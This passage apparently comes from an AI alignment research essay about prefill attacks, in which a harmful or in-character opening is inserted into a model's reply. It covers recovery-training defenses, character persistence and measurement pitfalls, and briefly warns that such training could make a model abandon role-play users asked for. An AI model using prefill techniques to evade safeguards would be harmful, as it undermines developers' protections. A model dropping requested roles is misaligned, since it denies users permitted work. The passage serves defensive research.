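All of these defenses are designed to produce refusals. Recovery training teaches the model to write a refusal after a harmful opening, and *J-Anchor* switches on only when a request looks risky. If a developer prefilled a harmless answer about kettles in a lighthouse keeper's voice, these defenses probably wouldn't bring the Assistant back. Their prefill curves could be flat on harmful requests while the threshold for the keeper stayed unchanged.

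Recovery training could be extended to character with little change. A triplet would contain a harmless question, an answer in the keeper's voice, and the Assistant's own answer, and the model would learn to switch to the Assistant after $k$ tokens of the keeper. The experiment could then measure whether the threshold also rises for characters left out of training. If it rose only for the trained characters, the model would have learned to drop certain voices instead of becoming more firmly the Assistant. The equivalent of a false refusal would be abandoning a role the user asked for, which would spoil ordinary role-play and fiction. The nearest existing result comes from the introspection stage in *Open Character Training*, although Maiya and colleagues tested it in a new turn and not partway through a reply.

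Developers could also begin earlier, by putting text about the Assistant and its conduct into the pretraining data. The base model would then learn about this character as it learns about lawyers and ghosts, including that the Assistant tends to stop when an answer goes wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable directions for several traits within the first 0.22% of pretraining, so a model could plausibly acquire a character very early. In the mixture account, this would give the Assistant more prior weight before post-training starts. It might also teach the model to recover, because the pretraining text could include replies that start badly and then change course. Developers would again have to check that the assistant doesn't decline harmless requests.

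Adding text about the Assistant to the pretraining data would make the measure misleading in a new way. Suppose an ordinary base model takes up the keeper's voice after 7 prefilled tokens and its chat version after 20, so that post-training accounts for 13 tokens. With the added text, the base model might switch after 18 tokens and the chat version after 22. The second chat model needs a longer prefill before it switches, but post-training now accounts for only 4 tokens. The per-token KL divergence between the base and chat models would shrink as well, and a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the alignment had become shallower. To avoid this, the researcher would need a third model for comparison, pretrained on the same data without the added text.
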